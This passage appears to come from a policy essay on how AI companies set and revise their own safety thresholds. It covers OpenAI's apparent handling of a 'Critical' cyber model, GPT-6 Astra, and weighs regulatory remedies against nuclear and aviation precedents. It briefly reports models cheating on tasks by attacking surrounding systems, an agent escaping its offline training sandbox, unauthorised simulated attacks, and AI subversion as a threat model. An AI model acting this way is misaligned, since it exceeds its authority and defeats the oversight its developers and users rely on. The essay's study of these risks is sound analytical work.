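The hardest case to judge is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

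On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

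So the company was deciding what a Critical model would need while it had one nearly ready to sell. That is when people are most likely to choose a standard they can already meet.

However, OpenAI added to its safeguards rather than simply approving the ones it already had. It suspended certain training for two weeks, and restarted a larger run only on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

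The announcement gives no minimum refusal rate for Astra. OpenAI might have required 90% in advance, or it might have seen the 91.5% result and decided it was enough. Readers cannot tell which, and a regulator would need to know. Since other safeguards back up the refusals, 91.5% could be adequate, but a company could make the same argument for 80%.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent that was supposed to train without internet access reached a public chatbot on the 20th. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor flagged the breach after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as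 a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off between safety and usefulness. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, but an assistant that persists may also push past limits its user wants it to respect.

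These decisions are evidence that companies don't always move the limit when it gets in the way. OpenAI held back a more persistent model despite a planned release date, and in November it acknowledged that its requirements slow releases. Anthropic raised its published rating of its own models' risk during 2026, which a company trying to keep its estimates low would be unlikely to do.

These decisions are weaker evidence about what happens when a company would lose its position by stopping. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks, and it had another flagship model on sale when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It did not publish the threshold that the model missed, so if GPT-6.2 passes, outsiders will not know whether the model improved or the threshold changed. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, but said it had decided this independently of any security incidents,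 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay is therefore little evidence of how the company responds to a failed test.

### Are AI companies weakening society's limits on risk?

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see a much larger problem than a few revised policies. They argue that because governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, AI companies and AI safety organisations have decided for themselves. These groups justify rapid adoption by pointing to a race with China and to speculative risks of extinction. As a result, in their view, AI escapes the limits that societies have applied to dangerous technology since the first nuclear plants.

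Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute call part of this process "safety revisionism", in which developers borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but change what they mean, so that weak evidence sounds as if it meets an established standard. A pass mark that did not specify the attacker would be open to the same abuse, since a developer could claim to have "passed an independent control evaluation" after testers spent an afternoon trying a list of prompts.

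Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and society's representatives decide how much to accept. By that standard, a company that chooses its own threshold, even a strict one, has taken over a public decision.

They also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This matters for subversion because thousands of copies of one AI model may share the same bad aims, whereas one disloyal employee does not usually mean that thousands of others are disloyal. A developer's system could therefore pose a greater risk than its employees do, even if it is no more likely than any one of them to sabotage its work.

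Khlaaf and Myers West are right that companies have filled a gap left by governments, but their history is too favorable to the older industries. They write that the United States set its safety thresholds largely through broad democratic deliberation, but the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft came from regulators who divided a rough accident rate by a convenient round number. Starr also went beyond measuring risk and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. And their main concern is military AI, where the pressure to hurry may be greater than for a system that writes software.

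The natural reply is that early limits should change. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" that it expects to update as it learns more. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would matter in 2026, and a company that could never revise its policy would either follow bad rules or write very vague ones.

This reply justifies some changes much better than others. If developers learn that a monitor misses half as many attacks as they had thought, they have a good reason to revise a pass mark that assumed the higher figure. But a rival's release is not evidence about how many deaths people should have to tolerate. Revisions based on evidence should also tighten limits about as often as they loosen them. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so its revisions have gone in both directions.

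Limits that change must also be based on a measure that outsiders can check. The thresholds OpenAI proposed in November would rely partly on perplexity. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's published values come from internal code and that nobody outside the company can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without appearing to cross a threshold.

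### Which remedies would have worked?

Each of the usual remedies would have caught some of these failures and missed others.

| Remedy | Would probably have caught | Could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A public body sets the limit | Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause | The 737 MAX, because the FAA had already set the limits |
| The developer registers the limit and test plan before testing | The shuttle seals' "safety factor of three" | Boeing's assumption about pilots, which came before certification |
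| The regulator assigns and pays the evaluators | Boeing's assumption about pilots | The changes to the nuclear threat, which the regulator made itself |
| The developer or regulator publishes reasons for any change | Unexplained weakening of company policies | A bad change with a plausible reason |
| The regulator makes a second estimate | The shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 | The second 737 MAX crash, because nothing followed automatically from the FAA's estimate |

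A public limit would stop a company from relaxing its own rule whenever a competitor moved ahead. But legislators and regulators may take years to set a figure that a company can choose in a week, and they may get it wrong. Lobbying would also shift to the public body that sets the limit. That body should therefore decide how much risk is tolerable before it asks developers what their safeguards can achieve. If it asks first, it may set the limit at whatever the industry can already do.

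Registration takes fewer resources. Medical researchers register trials so that they cannot later choose whichever outcome looks best, and AI developers could similarly give the regulator their pass mark, assumptions, scoring rules and number of campaigns before the first campaign that counts. OpenAI could have done this for Astra's refusal rate. The plan should leave the red team free to look for new attacks and follow up unexpected weaknesses. The regulator may need to keep some details confidential until the test is over, so that the developer cannot prepare only for that test. If the result suggests that the pass mark was badly chosen, the regulator can change it for the next applicant.

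### Who chooses and pays the testers?

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4, but it invites them itself and, under its 2025 framework, decides whether a model needs outside testing. Some draft laws would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

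A developer can gain from choosing even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly finding that a risky system meets the limit. If the developer can consult five of them independently and submit the most favourable report, the chance that at least one passes the system is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%

If the regulator assigns one evaluator, the chance stays at 20%.

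The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of tester and test can matter. In OpenAI's evaluations, it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authority. But according to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through software that other organisations rely on. Both findings could be correct, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to exceed its authority. A regulator that saw only OpenAI's results would have had too favourable a picture of the model.

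The regulator could charge every applicant a fee and use the money to hire evaluators. If each test cost $2 million, like the invented red team in an earlier section, testing 20 systems twice a year would cost $80 million. Finding the people might be harder, since six red-teamers working 60 days on each of 40 tests is 14,400 working days a year, or about 65 people working full time. Many of the best candidates will have worked for AI developers or will hope to, so the regulator would need rules about moving between it and the developers. It would also have to give outsiders access to some of the developers' most closely guarded secrets.

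### Reasons and second opinions

Publishing the reasons for a change takes little effort. OpenAI explained why it had stopped testing for persuasion, so critics could evaluate its argument. Published reasons would be more useful if they included the estimated risk under both the old rule and the new one. Readers could then see if, for example, a "clarification" had doubled the risk. Some changes, such as those to the nuclear design basis threat, have to stay partly secret, but an independent auditor could still read the full reasons for them.

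A second estimate costs more because the regulator needs staff who can model the risk without relying on the developer's assumptions. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates may be necessary because companies have an incentive to report low figures. The regulator could save effort by checking only the inputs that affect the result most. For subversion, this will often be the chance that the AI attempts it. The regulator's estimate could still contain the same mistakes as the developer's if both used the same data.

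The shuttle and the 737 MAX also show that a second estimate does nothing by itself. NASA's engineers estimated a risk about 1,000 times higher than its managers did, and the shuttles kept flying. An AI regulator could make the higher of the two estimates binding until the developer explained the difference. Under such a rule, the FAA's December 2018 estimate would have grounded the 737 MAX three months before the second crash. The rule would also delay some safe systems while experts debated the estimates.
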